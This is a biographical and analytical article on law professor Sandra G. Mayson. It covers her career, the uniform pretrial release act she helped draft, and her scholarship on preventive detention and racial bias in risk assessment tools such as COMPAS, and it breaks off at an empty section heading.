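# Sandra G. Mayson: Career and Scholarship on Bail, Preventive Detention and Crime Prediction

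## Education, public defense, academic posts and law reform

Sandra G. Mayson is an American legal scholar and Professor of Law at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School in Philadelphia. She teaches criminal law and evidence, and most of her writing is about when the government may jail a person, or limit their liberty in some milder way, because of a crime they might commit in the future. In *Exploring intersections between law and theory*, a 2020 University of Georgia profile from her years on the faculty there, she described the theme of her scholarship as "examining preventive interference with liberty and preventive restraint." Preventive restraint is any limit on liberty, from monitoring to jail, that the state imposes to prevent future harm rather than to punish a past act. She has studied it most in the setting of bail, and she worked as a public defender in New Orleans before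 she wrote about bail.

A criminal case in the United States usually starts with an arrest. A judge must then find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the offense. In Washington State, the judge must do this within 48 hours and must release the person without conditions if the grounds are missing, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5307* (2021). If the case goes on, the court decides what happens to the accused until trial, which may be months away. It can release the person on only a promise to return, known as release on recognizance. It can attach conditions, such as supervision, a travel ban, electronic monitoring or money bail, a sum the accused must post or pledge to go free before trial. Or it can order pretrial detention, which means jailing the accused before the case ends. The choice depends largely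 on guesses about whether the accused will come back to court, and whether they will commit a crime or threaten a witness in the meantime. Many courts now make those guesses with the help of a risk assessment tool, a checklist or algorithm that uses past data to estimate the chance of a future event, usually rearrest or a missed court date.

Most state constitutions contain a "right to bail," which the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Framework of Pretrial Release* explains as a right to leave jail before trial after agreeing to return for court. Money bail is only one of the conditions a court may attach to that release. A judge can therefore grant bail and still leave the accused in jail by setting a sum the accused cannot raise, and this is common. In *Uniform Law Commission*, its notes to a podcast episode on pretrial reform, the American Law Institute reported that local jails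 held 740,000 people, about two thirds of them awaiting trial, and that at least 27 percent of pretrial defendants could not afford their bail.

### Yale, New York University and New Orleans

Mayson received a BA in comparative literature from Yale in 2003, summa cum laude, working in French, English and Spanish. She received her law degree from New York University in 2009, magna cum laude, after serving as an articles editor of the *New York University Law Review*. Some of her early interests had little to do with bail. NYU gave her a full-tuition scholarship through its Institute for International Law and Justice, and her 2020 curriculum vitae lists a clerkship with an organization in Lima and Iquitos, Peru, an externship at Palau's mission to the United Nations, and a first publication on carbon footprint labels. Her other student jobs relate more clearly to her later work. She interned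 at the New York Civil Liberties Union, spent the summer of 2008 as a law clerk at Orleans Public Defenders, and then worked as an extern at the Immigrant Defense Project in New York.

After graduating, Mayson returned to New Orleans, where she worked as a public defender from 2009 to 2011, as a trial attorney and Equal Justice Works Fellow. Equal Justice Works is a nonprofit that pays new lawyers to spend their first years on public-interest work at a host organization. Public defenders are lawyers whom the government pays to represent people who cannot afford one. They argue for the client's release, investigate the charge, negotiate with the prosecutor, and try the case if the client does not plead guilty. The federal constitution requires states to provide these lawyers, but, according to *Public Defense and Padilla Structures and Issues at State Level Offices*, each state may organize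 the service as it likes.

Her trial practice lasted about two years, and her standing on questions of bail rests mainly on the research she did afterwards. She traces that research to the practice. She told the University of Georgia that she "loved representing people charged with crime" and found it "thrilling, gratifying and challenging" to sit face to face with someone in a bad situation and act as that person's advocate. She also saw what the profile calls the "injustices and unfairness" of the system. The work led her to believe that the criminal justice system needs clearer goals. Making conduct a crime and punishing it does prevent some harm, she said, but it is "not the best public safety tool in every situation."

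In New Orleans she also trained other defenders on the immigration consequences of a conviction, according to her biography in the Moritz College of Law's *2026 Bodiker Lecture*. A guilty plea that brings little or no jail time can look like a good bargain to a citizen but lead to deportation for a noncitizen. In 2010, during Mayson's time in the office, the Supreme Court held in *Padilla v. Kentucky* that defense lawyers have a duty to advise noncitizen clients about this risk. The Court did not explain how to meet that duty, which left defender offices with little guidance. *Padilla Unfulfilled* (2026), a law review article on the aftermath, argues that the decision has still not won widespread acceptance in practice. Mayson had come to her office from an organization that specialized in the field, but her biographers mention the training only briefly, so its scale is hard to judge. Her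 first law review article, published in 2015, was on the related subject of collateral consequences, the legal restrictions that follow a conviction but are not part of the sentence.

### Clerkships, fellowships and teaching

Mayson left New Orleans in 2011 for a year as a legal fellow at the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania. She then worked as a law clerk, an assistant who researches cases and helps a judge draft opinions. She clerked for Judge Dolores K. Sloviter of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia (2012–13), and Judge L. Felipe Restrepo of the federal trial court in the same city (2013–14).

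Her next two posts were fellowships, a common route into law teaching. In 2014–15 she held the Furman Fellowship at NYU, which gives graduates of the school who want academic careers time to research and write. From 2015 to 2017 she was a research fellow at Penn's Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice, which studies how errors arise in criminal justice and how institutions can prevent them. In those years she began to publish on bail with Paul Heaton and Megan Stevenson.

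The University of Georgia School of Law hired Mayson as an assistant professor in 2017 to teach criminal law, evidence and a course on criminal justice reform. In 2020, she received a teaching prize named for C. Ronald Ellington and the John C. O'Byrne Memorial Award for contributions to relations between students and faculty, and was designated a Faculty Marshal. By then, her article "Bias In, Bias Out" had also won a prize for junior scholars. She spent 2020–21 as a visitor at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School, whose *Infusion of Talent with Five New Faculty Members* lists her among the professors who joined its standing faculty for 2021–22.

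At Penn she is an Associate Director of the Institute for Law & Philosophy and an Associate Editor of the journal *Law & Philosophy*, according to the American Law Institute's *Professor Sandra G. Mayson*. She is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential restatements of American law. The philosophical posts fit her subject. *Law School adds new faculty for 2020-21*, the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School notice that announced Mayson's visit, also introduced Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, co-director of the same institute and co-editor-in-chief of the same journal. Ferzan had won an American Philosophical Association prize for an article on how the state might justify depriving dangerous but responsible people of liberty, a question close to Mayson's.

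She held the same position in 2026, when Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law invited her to give its annual lecture on criminal justice. The college described two of her current projects. One is an article on the constitutional standards for pretrial detention, a topic already listed among the works in progress on her 2020 curriculum vitae. The other, on law and consciousness, appears to be a new subject for her.

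### The Uniform Pretrial Release and Detention Act

Legislators had rewritten American bail law twice before Mayson worked on it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that in 1966 Congress created a presumption of release for people facing federal charges that did not carry the death penalty, restricted money bail, and told judges to consider factors such as a defendant's ties to the community. Many states copied the law. But in the 1970s and 1980s, many jurisdictions limited the right to release on bail.

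In the latest round of bail reform, Mayson served as Associate Reporter for the Uniform Law Commission's act on bail. The commission, whose members come from every state, has met since 1892 to draft statutes that state legislatures may choose to adopt. The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* explains that a reporter, usually a law professor who knows the subject, does the expert drafting for a committee of commissioners. Reporters are paid a modest fee and have no vote. According to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2020), only the commissioners on the committee decide what goes into an act, and the whole commission must debate the draft at two or more annual meetings before the states vote on it. At least twenty states must vote in favor, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting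 Committees* (2026). The finished text is therefore a committee's compromise, and not every clause should be read as Mayson's own opinion.

The work took about two years. Mayson developed and presented drafts at six committee meetings between November 2018 and June 2020, the last two by video, and the text had its first full reading in July 2019, when she presented it. Its working title was the Alternatives to Bail Act, but the commission approved it at its 2020 annual meeting as the Uniform Pretrial Release and Detention Act. The new name is more accurate because the act keeps both bail and detention and regulates them.

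Five Washington state senators introduced a version of the uniform act, *Senate Bill 5307* (2021), at the commission's request. The bill gives the clearest account of how the scheme would work, though the senators adapted some details to Washington law. The scheme begins at arrest. For minor offenses, the uniform act provides for police to issue a citation, a written allegation of an offense, instead of making an arrest. Under the Washington bill, an officer who arrests someone without a warrant may hold that person until the first court appearance only on certain grounds, such as probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime against another individual or is unlikely to answer a summons.

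Anyone still in custody would get a release hearing within 48 hours, with a lawyer, at public expense if necessary. The judge would consider only the risks listed in the bill: that the person is likely to abscond, miss court, obstruct justice or violate a protection order, or that there is a substantial risk of a violent crime. The risk would have to be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a stricter standard than "more likely than not" but less strict than the one for a criminal conviction. If the judge found no such risk, the person would be released on recognizance.

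The bill distinguishes absconding, which means missing court with intent to avoid or delay the case, from simply failing to appear, as when someone forgets the date or cannot get a ride. The judge may treat the two differently at later stages. If there is a risk of either, the judge must first consider whether practical assistance or a voluntary service, such as a housing program, would address it. The judge may impose restrictions only if that would not be enough, and must then choose the least restrictive ones reasonably necessary and give reasons on the record. The bill does not mention risk assessment tools, although a pretrial services agency could presumably include a score in the "relevant information" it provides to the judge.

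A separate section limits secured bonds, which are backed by a deposit or other collateral. The judge generally may not require one that costs more than the person can pay within 24 hours, or use one to keep someone in jail. For charges below a felony, the judge may not require a secured bond unless the person has absconded or has missed court three or more times. Fear that the person will commit a violent crime is not ordinarily a ground for requiring one.

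The bill has a large exception. If the charge is serious enough (in Washington, an offense punishable by life in prison or a felony in the two highest classes), the judge may set an unaffordable sum after making the same findings that would support an order of temporary detention. People could still be held in jail because they can't pay, but the judge would have to justify the result as detention, with evidence and written or recorded reasons. In an ordinary bail system, people can end up in jail this way without anyone having decided to detain them. A reformer who wanted to abolish money bail would consider the exception a serious concession.

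The last stage is the detention hearing, which must take place within three working days of an order keeping the accused in custody. The accused may see the prosecution's evidence before the hearing, and may testify, call witnesses and cross-examine during it. The judge may continue the detention only for one of the serious charges, and only on clear and convincing evidence that no less restrictive condition would address the risk. If the accused is still in jail only because of an unpaid bond, that counts as initial evidence that they cannot pay it.

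No state appears to have adopted the act. The Washington bill went to a Senate committee in January 2021. The *Supplement* from LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, last lists the bill as reintroduced and retained by the Senate in January 2022. Illinois went further than the commission proposed. Advancing Pretrial's *State Pretrial Advancement* reports that in September 2023 it became the first state to end money bail completely. Other states are tightening release. *States Rapidly Advancing Wide-Ranging Bail Reform* (2026), from ALEC, an advocacy group that favors the tightening, cites a North Carolina law passed after a man whom a court had released without bail killed a passenger on public transport in Charlotte. With states moving in opposite directions, a compromise text has few natural supporters, and its prospects now seem poorer than in 2020.

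### Briefs and advice

Mayson has also co-written amicus briefs in litigation over money bail. An amicus brief is a written argument to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. Mayson lists briefs on behalf of criminal law professors in bail reform lawsuits before five courts: the supreme courts of California, Nevada and Pennsylvania, and the federal appeals courts for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) and the Eleventh Circuit (Georgia, Florida and Alabama). The effect of such briefs is difficult to measure because judges need not disclose whether a brief influenced them.

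Her advisory work has dealt more directly with prediction. She was a member of the MacArthur Foundation's Pretrial Risk Assessment Project. In February 2020 she presented "Bias In, Bias Out" to the pretrial working group of the California Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

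## When may the state detain someone for a crime not yet committed?

### Punishment and prevention

Mayson first worked out her view of preventive restraint in *Collateral Consequences and the Preventive State* (2015). The article concerns the collateral consequences of conviction, which include bars on public housing and many occupations, loss of the vote, deportation, and registration as a sex offender. Mayson writes that about 8 percent of American adults have a felony conviction, and that the restrictions can leave them in a lower legal class permanently. People who challenge the restrictions in court almost always lose, because judges classify the restrictions as civil regulation. The constitutional limits on punishment therefore do not apply, and a regulation usually survives if the legislature had any rational basis for it.

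Most scholars who had written on the subject wanted judges to reclassify collateral consequences as punishment, which Mayson thought was a mistake. She defined punishment as a deprivation the state justifies by a judgment about past blame, and preventive restraint as one it justifies by a judgment about future risk. A law that keeps people with drug convictions out of public housing rests mainly on a guess about what they will do there. Risk cannot justify punishment, because nobody is to blame for a crime they have not committed. Calling the housing law punishment would weaken the link between punishment and guilt, and the state would not have to defend its guess. She wanted judges to ask how serious and how likely the feared harm is, how much liberty the restriction takes away, and whether something milder would work. She expected most collateral consequences to fail that test.

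This is a risky litigation strategy because it gives up the protections that come with punishment in return for a stricter review that judges had so far declined to carry out. Brian Murray's *Are Collateral Consequences Deserved?* (2020) instead looks for the limit in what the offender deserves. Mayson's article also left open how much risk is enough, which bail reform soon made a practical question.

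### The driver and the defendant

By the late 2010s, bail reformers wanted courts to jail people only for the risk they posed, not for lack of money. The usual method was a risk assessment tool, and someone had to choose the score at which it would recommend jail. In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson observed that there had been almost no public debate about this choice. The label "high risk" can also mislead. In the federal tool's top group, only 10 percent of people were rearrested before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely used tool in state courts, flags some people as high risk for violence, and about 8.6 percent of them were rearrested for a violent crime within six months.

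She then imagined a state whose Department of Motor Vehicles checks every visitor's criminal record and sends anyone with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months to short-term detention. Most people would presumably find this intolerable. Yet 16 percent is about the rearrest rate among defendants whom a Florida pretrial tool classifies as high risk. If the state may jail the defendant but not the driver, something about having a criminal charge must justify the difference, because the risk is the same for both. Mayson considered constitutional law, morality and practical drawbacks, and concluded that none of them supplies a clear difference.

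The argument concerns only detention to prevent new crimes unrelated to the pending case. Mayson accepts that the state may sometimes detain defendants to stop them from fleeing or threatening witnesses, because a court cannot try cases otherwise. She also accepts that a charge can be evidence of danger. If a recent robbery charge makes another robbery more likely, the estimate of the defendant's risk should go up, and the defendant should then be compared with a driver who poses an equally high risk.

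### What *Salerno* decided

The Supreme Court has ruled directly on this kind of detention only once, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Three years earlier, Congress had authorized federal judges to detain defendants they found dangerous. A court detained Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro under the new law, and they argued that the Constitution forbids jailing people simply to prevent future crimes. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed.

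Mayson reads *Salerno* as holding only that the Constitution does not rule out preventive detention in every case, though lawyers widely took the decision as a strong endorsement of the practice. The Court weighed the public interest in safety against the individual's interest in liberty. It also relied on the limits in the statute, which covered very serious charges and required the government to show danger at a hearing. Detention before trial was to remain a "carefully limited exception," but the Court never said how much danger would justify it, and detention became more common. About 24 percent of federal defendants stayed in jail until trial before 1984, and at least 64 percent did by 2010. These figures include people whom judges held for other reasons, such as flight risk, so *Salerno* can explain only part of the rise.

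Mayson argues that nothing in this balancing is specific to defendants. The Court's own examples of permissible detention included enemy aliens and dangerous people with mental illness, who can be detained without a criminal charge. A good objection is that in cases on civil commitment, the confinement of dangerous people outside the criminal process, the Court has required a mental disorder that makes it hard for them to control themselves. It required no such disorder in *Salerno*, which suggests that defendants do get less protection. Mayson answers with *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), in which the Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep confining a man acquitted by reason of insanity who no longer had a mental disorder. The majority objected that his confinement, unlike detention in *Salerno*, had no time limit, and the justice with the deciding vote left open whether a narrower scheme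 would be constitutional. Mayson claims only that the law is unsettled, and these cases are enough to show that.

Mayson's reading of the law on searches is harder to accept. Police may search people under arrest in ways they could not search a passer-by. She says only the needs of the prosecution, such as finding weapons or establishing who someone is, justify this. But in *Maryland v. King* (2013) the Court let police take DNA from people under arrest, on the ground that it helped to identify them. Mayson calls that premise "patently false" and thinks the real purpose was to solve other crimes. She takes the Court's pretense as a sign that it still felt bound to justify such searches by the needs of the prosecution, though a skeptic could reply that the defendant lost anyway.

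### Does a charge weaken a person's claim to liberty?

Unlike the driver, a person charged on good evidence has probably done something wrong. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler argued on this basis that detention may be justified if a court finds, on the best evidence available, that the defendant abused their freedom by committing a serious crime. Mayson also built versions of the argument from the work of two philosophers of law, H.L.A. Hart and R.A. Duff. In the version based on Hart, people who choose to break the law accept the known consequences, which could include preventive detention. In the version based on Duff, citizens owe each other some reassurance that they can be trusted, and people who have behaved dangerously owe more of it. Duff himself rejects this as a ground for detaining people to prevent unrelated crimes.

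All of these arguments depend on the defendant being guilty, and no court has established that before trial. Fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests lead to a conviction. Mayson relies on *In re Winship* (1970), where the Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state condemns someone as a criminal, even in juvenile cases whose consequences are not officially punishment. She admits that *Winship* does not settle the matter, because it concerned final verdicts and a few weeks in jail might require less proof. But anyone who takes that view has to say how much proof is needed, for which offenses, and what chance the defense would have to respond. They also have to say whether a murder charge justifies more restraint than a shoplifting charge if the alleged shoplifter is more dangerous.

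This shifts the burden of argument to the other side but does not refute its position. Mayson strengthened that position in one respect when she withdrew, in a footnote, her 2015 claim that people can forfeit rights only through blameworthy conduct. She later helped draft a uniform act, and Washington's version of it allows detention only on serious charges. That limit fits Alschuler's theory more easily than hers. But a serious charge can also be evidence of risk, and a committee wrote the act, so the limit may not reflect her own view.

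Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argued that once the state has a dangerous defendant in custody, it is directly responsible for the harm that person does if it lets them go. Mayson replies that this assumes the state had a right to keep them. If a health department quarantined a nurse who had treated Ebola patients, released her on time, and she assaulted someone a week later, nobody would blame the department, because it had no authority to hold her any longer. Unlike quarantine, an arrest can be a warning that someone is dangerous. But a duty to prevent crime does not permit every means of preventing it, and the state could respond to the warning with help or services.

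The warning matters more if detention is purely a question of costs and benefits, since it is cheaper to detain someone who is already in custody. In Mayson's example, the state detains ten defendants who each have a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault. Using published estimates, she put the cost of detention at $40,300 per person and the cost of an assault at $119,812. The ten detentions cost $403,000 and prevent one assault on average. If the ten are drivers instead, the police must first arrest them, at perhaps $900 each, which raises the total to $412,000. Detention breaks even at a risk of 33.64 percent for defendants and 34.39 percent for drivers, a gap much too small for any existing tool to detect. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding dangerous drivers. Mayson expects large government databases to make that cheap, but screening a whole population would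 intrude on people's privacy, a problem she mentions only briefly.

### What parity would change

Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant to prevent unrelated crimes than to restrain anyone else who poses the same risk. She calls this the parity principle. It does not specify how much risk justifies detention. If some level of risk could justify detaining the driver, the same level could justify detaining a defendant, and if no level could, courts may not detain defendants as dangerous at all. Mayson thinks a high enough risk can justify locking up responsible adults for what they might do, though many scholars believe the state may never do so.

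Quarantine, commitment and similar laws are mostly about preventing physical harm, so Mayson suggested that severe restraints should require at least a substantial likelihood of serious violent crime within six months. She did not say whether "substantial" meant 5, 30 or 60 percent, and thought reformers should debate the figure. Under her proposal, statutes would state the standard, ideally as a number, and courts could not detain someone if a milder measure, such as GPS monitoring, would bring the risk below that standard.

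The tools would also have to change, because many of them predict any new arrest, which can include arrests for trivial offenses. The people most likely to be arrested for any offense are not the ones most likely to be arrested for violence. In a study of COMPAS, a commercial tool, 42.1 percent of the highest-risk group were arrested again within six months, but only 8 percent of the group at highest risk of violence were arrested for a violent crime.

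Most of these changes follow from the minimum, not from parity itself. A legislature could achieve parity by making it easier to detain everyone. Mayson calls this a real concern and hopes that voters will be more careful with a rule that could apply to them. Parity also concerns only what the state may do, so a state could still choose to detain only defendants. She concedes that a recent charge for violence predicts more violence so well that defendants may be the only people who qualify for detention.

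### Comparing jail with crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Mayson and Megan Stevenson, a law professor with a doctorate in economics, looked for the missing threshold. They accepted the balancing test in *Salerno* for the sake of argument and asked what it would require if courts applied it seriously. They drew two rules from the case law: detention must prevent more harm than it causes, and the harm to the detainee must count in full, because the state may not punish anyone before conviction.

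Economists usually compare such harms in dollars, often by asking people what they would pay to avoid them, but the answers depend on how much money people have. The $40,300 estimate in the 2018 article had a related flaw. It drew on a study that valued 90 days of freedom at about $1,050, inferred from the bail that defendants in Philadelphia paid. A poor defendant may value freedom far more than that and still be unable to pay.

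Stevenson and Mayson therefore left money out. They ran surveys, the first in 2017, that asked people to imagine themselves both as a jail detainee and as a crime victim. Some questions asked how much jail time would be "as bad as being the victim of a burglary." Others had them choose, for example, between a month in jail and being burgled. The method, which Stevenson and Mayson call relative harm valuation, borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

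The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. (Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, a summary that the two wrote with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, gives one day for both burglary and robbery.) The answers hardly varied with race, gender or social class.

If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, the state can justify jailing someone for a month to prevent an assault only if that person would otherwise be certain to commit one. The 2018 article's dollar estimates had put the break-even point at about a one-in-three chance, for detention that could last much longer than a month.

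Real predictions are far from certain. Stevenson and Mayson cite a 2010 study of COMPAS in which people in the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offense within a month. At that rate, the state would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offense that would have led to an arrest. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (2021), written for general readers and published in The Appeal, they concluded that jailing them would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

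The figure of 40 is rough. It treats every violent offense as an aggravated assault, though some are less serious and a few are killings. It is also based on arrests, and many violent crimes never lead to one. If police made an arrest for only one violent offense in four, the true risk would be 10 percent and the ratio would fall to ten to one. The calculation also uses the average risk for a statistical group. A judge who hears of a specific, credible threat may have much more information than the tool uses, and The Appeal article allows for detention in cases of acute danger.

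### Objections to the survey

People who have never been to jail may misjudge what it is like. Mayson and Stevenson answer that experience made little difference to the responses. Nearly a third of the sample said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. According to The Appeal, both groups' median answers were almost the same as the overall medians. This is reassuring, though having a loved one in jail is different from being there. Charlie Carter, who praised the study on a personal blog, reports that the survey first asked people to imagine the worst consequences, a prompt that could push answers up. Bambauer and Roth, who independently developed the same method to study prison sentences, also found a strong aversion to incarceration. But Inquest notes that the women in their study were more willing than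 the men to suffer a physical attack instead, a difference that did not appear in Mayson and Stevenson's results.

The survey also leaves out everyone except the detainee and the victim. Crime frightens neighbors, and jail costs taxpayers money and can take a parent from a child. Stevenson and Mayson did not measure these effects, but they expect them to fall on both sides and not to change the main result. Their expectation is reasonable because, at 40 to one, a violent crime would have to do 39 times as much harm to other people as to its victim before detention prevented as much harm as it caused, even if jail harmed nobody but the detainee.

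The hardest objection is that people under arrest deserve less concern than crime victims, because they are partly to blame for the risk they pose. Many people feel this way. Stevenson and Mayson reply, as Mayson did in 2018, that this view conflicts with the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishment before trial. They also admit that the feeling is strong and sometimes seems right, for instance when the choice is between the accused and someone the accused has credibly threatened. They leave the conflict unresolved, but suspect that courts already discount detainees' welfare without saying so, and that this is the most likely explanation for how many people are in jail.

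A single objection would have to be very large to close a gap of 40 to one. For example, a court that relied only on giving detainees' welfare less weight would have to count a detainee's suffering at one fortieth of a victim's to justify detaining the COMPAS group. Smaller objections can close most of the gap together because their effects multiply. If only one violent offense in four leads to an arrest, respondents overstated the harm of jail fourfold, and an arrested person's welfare counts for half, the ratio falls to 1.25 to one. Someone who accepted all three assumptions could defend detaining people whose risk is only slightly higher than the COMPAS group's. They would also have to defend openly the lower weight given to detainees' welfare, which courts have not had to do.

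## Why prediction reproduces racial inequality: "Bias In, Bias Out"

### The dispute over COMPAS

Some of the people a court detains because of a forecast would have committed no crime. Who suffers from these mistaken forecasts became a public controversy in May 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and used public records to see who picked up a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a forecast of rearrest. Among defendants who avoided rearrest, 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had received such a forecast (the false-positive rate). The opposite error was more common for white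 defendants. COMPAS had rated 47.7 percent of rearrested white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of rearrested black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, responded using the same data. Roughly 60 percent of people with a high score were later rearrested, whether they were black or white, so a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, a property statisticians call predictive parity.

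Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, starts from this dispute and argues that both sides were right. It won the 2018 junior scholar competition of the Association of American Law Schools' criminal justice section. (The University of Georgia School of Law's *Mayson wins AALS Junior Scholar Award for scholarly work* (2018) calls it the 2019 award, because she received it that January.)

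Her demonstration uses two groups of ten arrested people, here called A and B. Within a year, police will rearrest two people in A and one in B, so the base rates are 20 percent and 10 percent. A tool forecasts rearrest for four people in A and two in B. Half of its rearrest forecasts in each group are correct, as Northpointe would want. But the tool wrongly flags two of the eight people in A who avoid rearrest, and one of the nine in B. The false-positive rates are therefore 25 percent and 11 percent, the same kind of gap that ProPublica found.

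The gap follows from a general relation between the false-positive rate (FPR) and the base rate (p):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of rearrest forecasts that prove correct. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged. The relation follows from counting. Correct rearrest forecasts make up p × TPR of the whole group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of wrong forecasts for each correct one, gives the wrong forecasts as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who avoid rearrest. In both of Mayson's groups, the tool flags everyone who is later rearrested, so TPR is 1, and half of its rearrest forecasts are correct, so (1 − PPV) / PPV is also 1. The share of people wrongly flagged among those who avoid rearrest is therefore 0.2/0.8,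 or 25 percent, for A and 0.1/0.9, or 11 percent, for B. ProPublica's counts also fit the relation.

| Group | Base rate (p) | PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| Broward County, black defendants | 51.4% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 44.9% |
| Broward County, white defendants | 39.4% | 59.1% | 52.3% | 23.5% |

Base rates alone do not determine the size of the Broward gap. Among defendants who were later rearrested, COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants. Mayson argues that both disparities arise because a group with a higher average risk of arrest has more members above any given cutoff, including more who will never be rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The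 error also distorted the PPV figures but barely changed the false-positive rates, so the main finding stands.

Computer scientists including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg have proved that if groups have different base rates and forecasts are sometimes wrong, no tool can equalize PPV, the false-positive rate and the share of rearrests it misses all at once. In Mayson's example, to raise B's false-positive rate to 25 percent, the tool must flag more people in B who will avoid rearrest, and then only about 31 percent of its rearrest forecasts for B are correct. It can lower that percentage for A to roughly the same level by missing one of A's two rearrests, but then it misses half the rearrests in A and none in B.

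### Prediction as a mirror

"Bias In, Bias Out" takes its title from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out." Mayson argues that "all prediction functions like a mirror." A forecaster looks for traits that went with an event in the past and assumes that, if nobody intervenes, they will go with it again. If the event happened more often to black people, an accurate forecast will predict it for them more often in future. The same is true of a judge who reads a criminal record and forms a hunch, though the hunch reflects the past less clearly. The target variable, the event that the forecaster sets out to predict, therefore matters most for racial disparity.

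Most tools predict arrest, because nobody has a full record of crime. In 2017, police agencies that reported to the FBI cleared only 45.6 percent of violent offenses and 17.6 percent of property offenses by arrest. Mayson calculated that the black arrest rate that year was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, the black rate was about seven times the white rate.

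Two things could produce such figures. Police may arrest black people more often than their conduct warrants, as they have done for marijuana, which black and white people use at about the same rate. Arrest rates then overstate how often black people offend, and a tool that predicts arrest will exaggerate the danger black defendants pose. Or the groups may really commit a given crime at different rates. Mayson attributes any such difference to social conditions, not innate propensity. She cites segregation and poverty for street crime, and access to the upper levels of finance for large financial frauds, which white men disproportionately commit. The researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp think arrests for violence do reflect a difference in offending. Mayson takes no position, saying she has "neither the data nor the expertise to judge."

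The two problems call for different responses. If arrests measure offending inaccurately, a better target variable might remove the error. If no better one exists, the state should stop making the prediction. If offending rates really differ by race, the forecast may be informative, but it cannot be racially neutral. Mayson concedes that it will sometimes be impossible to tell which problem is present.

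The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth challenged the slogan in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2020). They modeled police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and are prejudiced against black people. Suppose unprejudiced officers search only the ten most suspicious-looking of a hundred black pedestrians and find contraband on five. An algorithm trained on those searches will estimate that half of black pedestrians carry it. If prejudiced officers search all hundred and find contraband on eight, the estimate will be 8 percent. The more prejudiced the officers are, the more favorable the algorithm becomes to the group they harass. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

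Their result concerns prejudice that affects whose outcomes enter the data. They assume that the outcome, whether a searched person had contraband, is recorded accurately. Mayson is concerned with an outcome that policing helps to create. In their model, the algorithm also reproduces the prejudice, as is commonly expected, if it predicts the officer's decision to search or treats everyone who was not searched as having no contraband. Rearrest data resemble that last case because they count everyone who escaped arrest as having committed no crime. Bias reversal could still affect bail tools, because courts can observe rearrest only among people they release. If judges released only those black defendants who seemed exceptionally safe, the data might understate the risk of other black defendants.

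### Removing race from the inputs

The most common proposal for making the tools fair is to withhold race from them, along with close correlates such as zip code. Mayson answers with an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested black men constantly for trivial things, so three past arrests suggested only that a black man had been living in the city. They hardly ever arrested white men, and a white man with three arrests was "really bad news." A tool without data on race must treat the two records alike, so it will overstate the black man's risk relative to the white man's.

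Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand, who build crime-prediction tools, each found that past misdemeanor convictions predicted future serious arrests less well for people of color than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its proposed tool for a similar reason, even though this made the tool less accurate. Mayson would consider letting a more sophisticated algorithm take race into account, so that it could learn how well an arrest predicts risk for each group.

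Her example works best if the tool predicts serious crime. If it predicts any arrest, and police keep arresting black men for trivial things, a tool that takes race into account might correctly give the black man the higher score. So the remedy depends on a sound target variable. Mayson herself makes the related point that as long as the target correlates with race, neither removing race nor adding it will make the forecasts equal.

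Most people in the field also assume that using race would be unconstitutional. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that some ways of taking race into account when building a model may not count as discrimination at all. But the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, which makes Mayson's suggestion look harder to defend than it did in 2019. Chika Okafor's *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness*, a policy brief from about 2025, reports economic research in which colorblind policies systematically create inequality. It concerns access to opportunity through social networks, so it supports Mayson's doubts about colorblindness but does not test her claims about crime prediction. Mayson planned a fuller treatment in "Algorithmic Fairness and the Myth of Colorblindness," a manuscript dated January 2019 that appears never to have been published.

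### Equalizing the results

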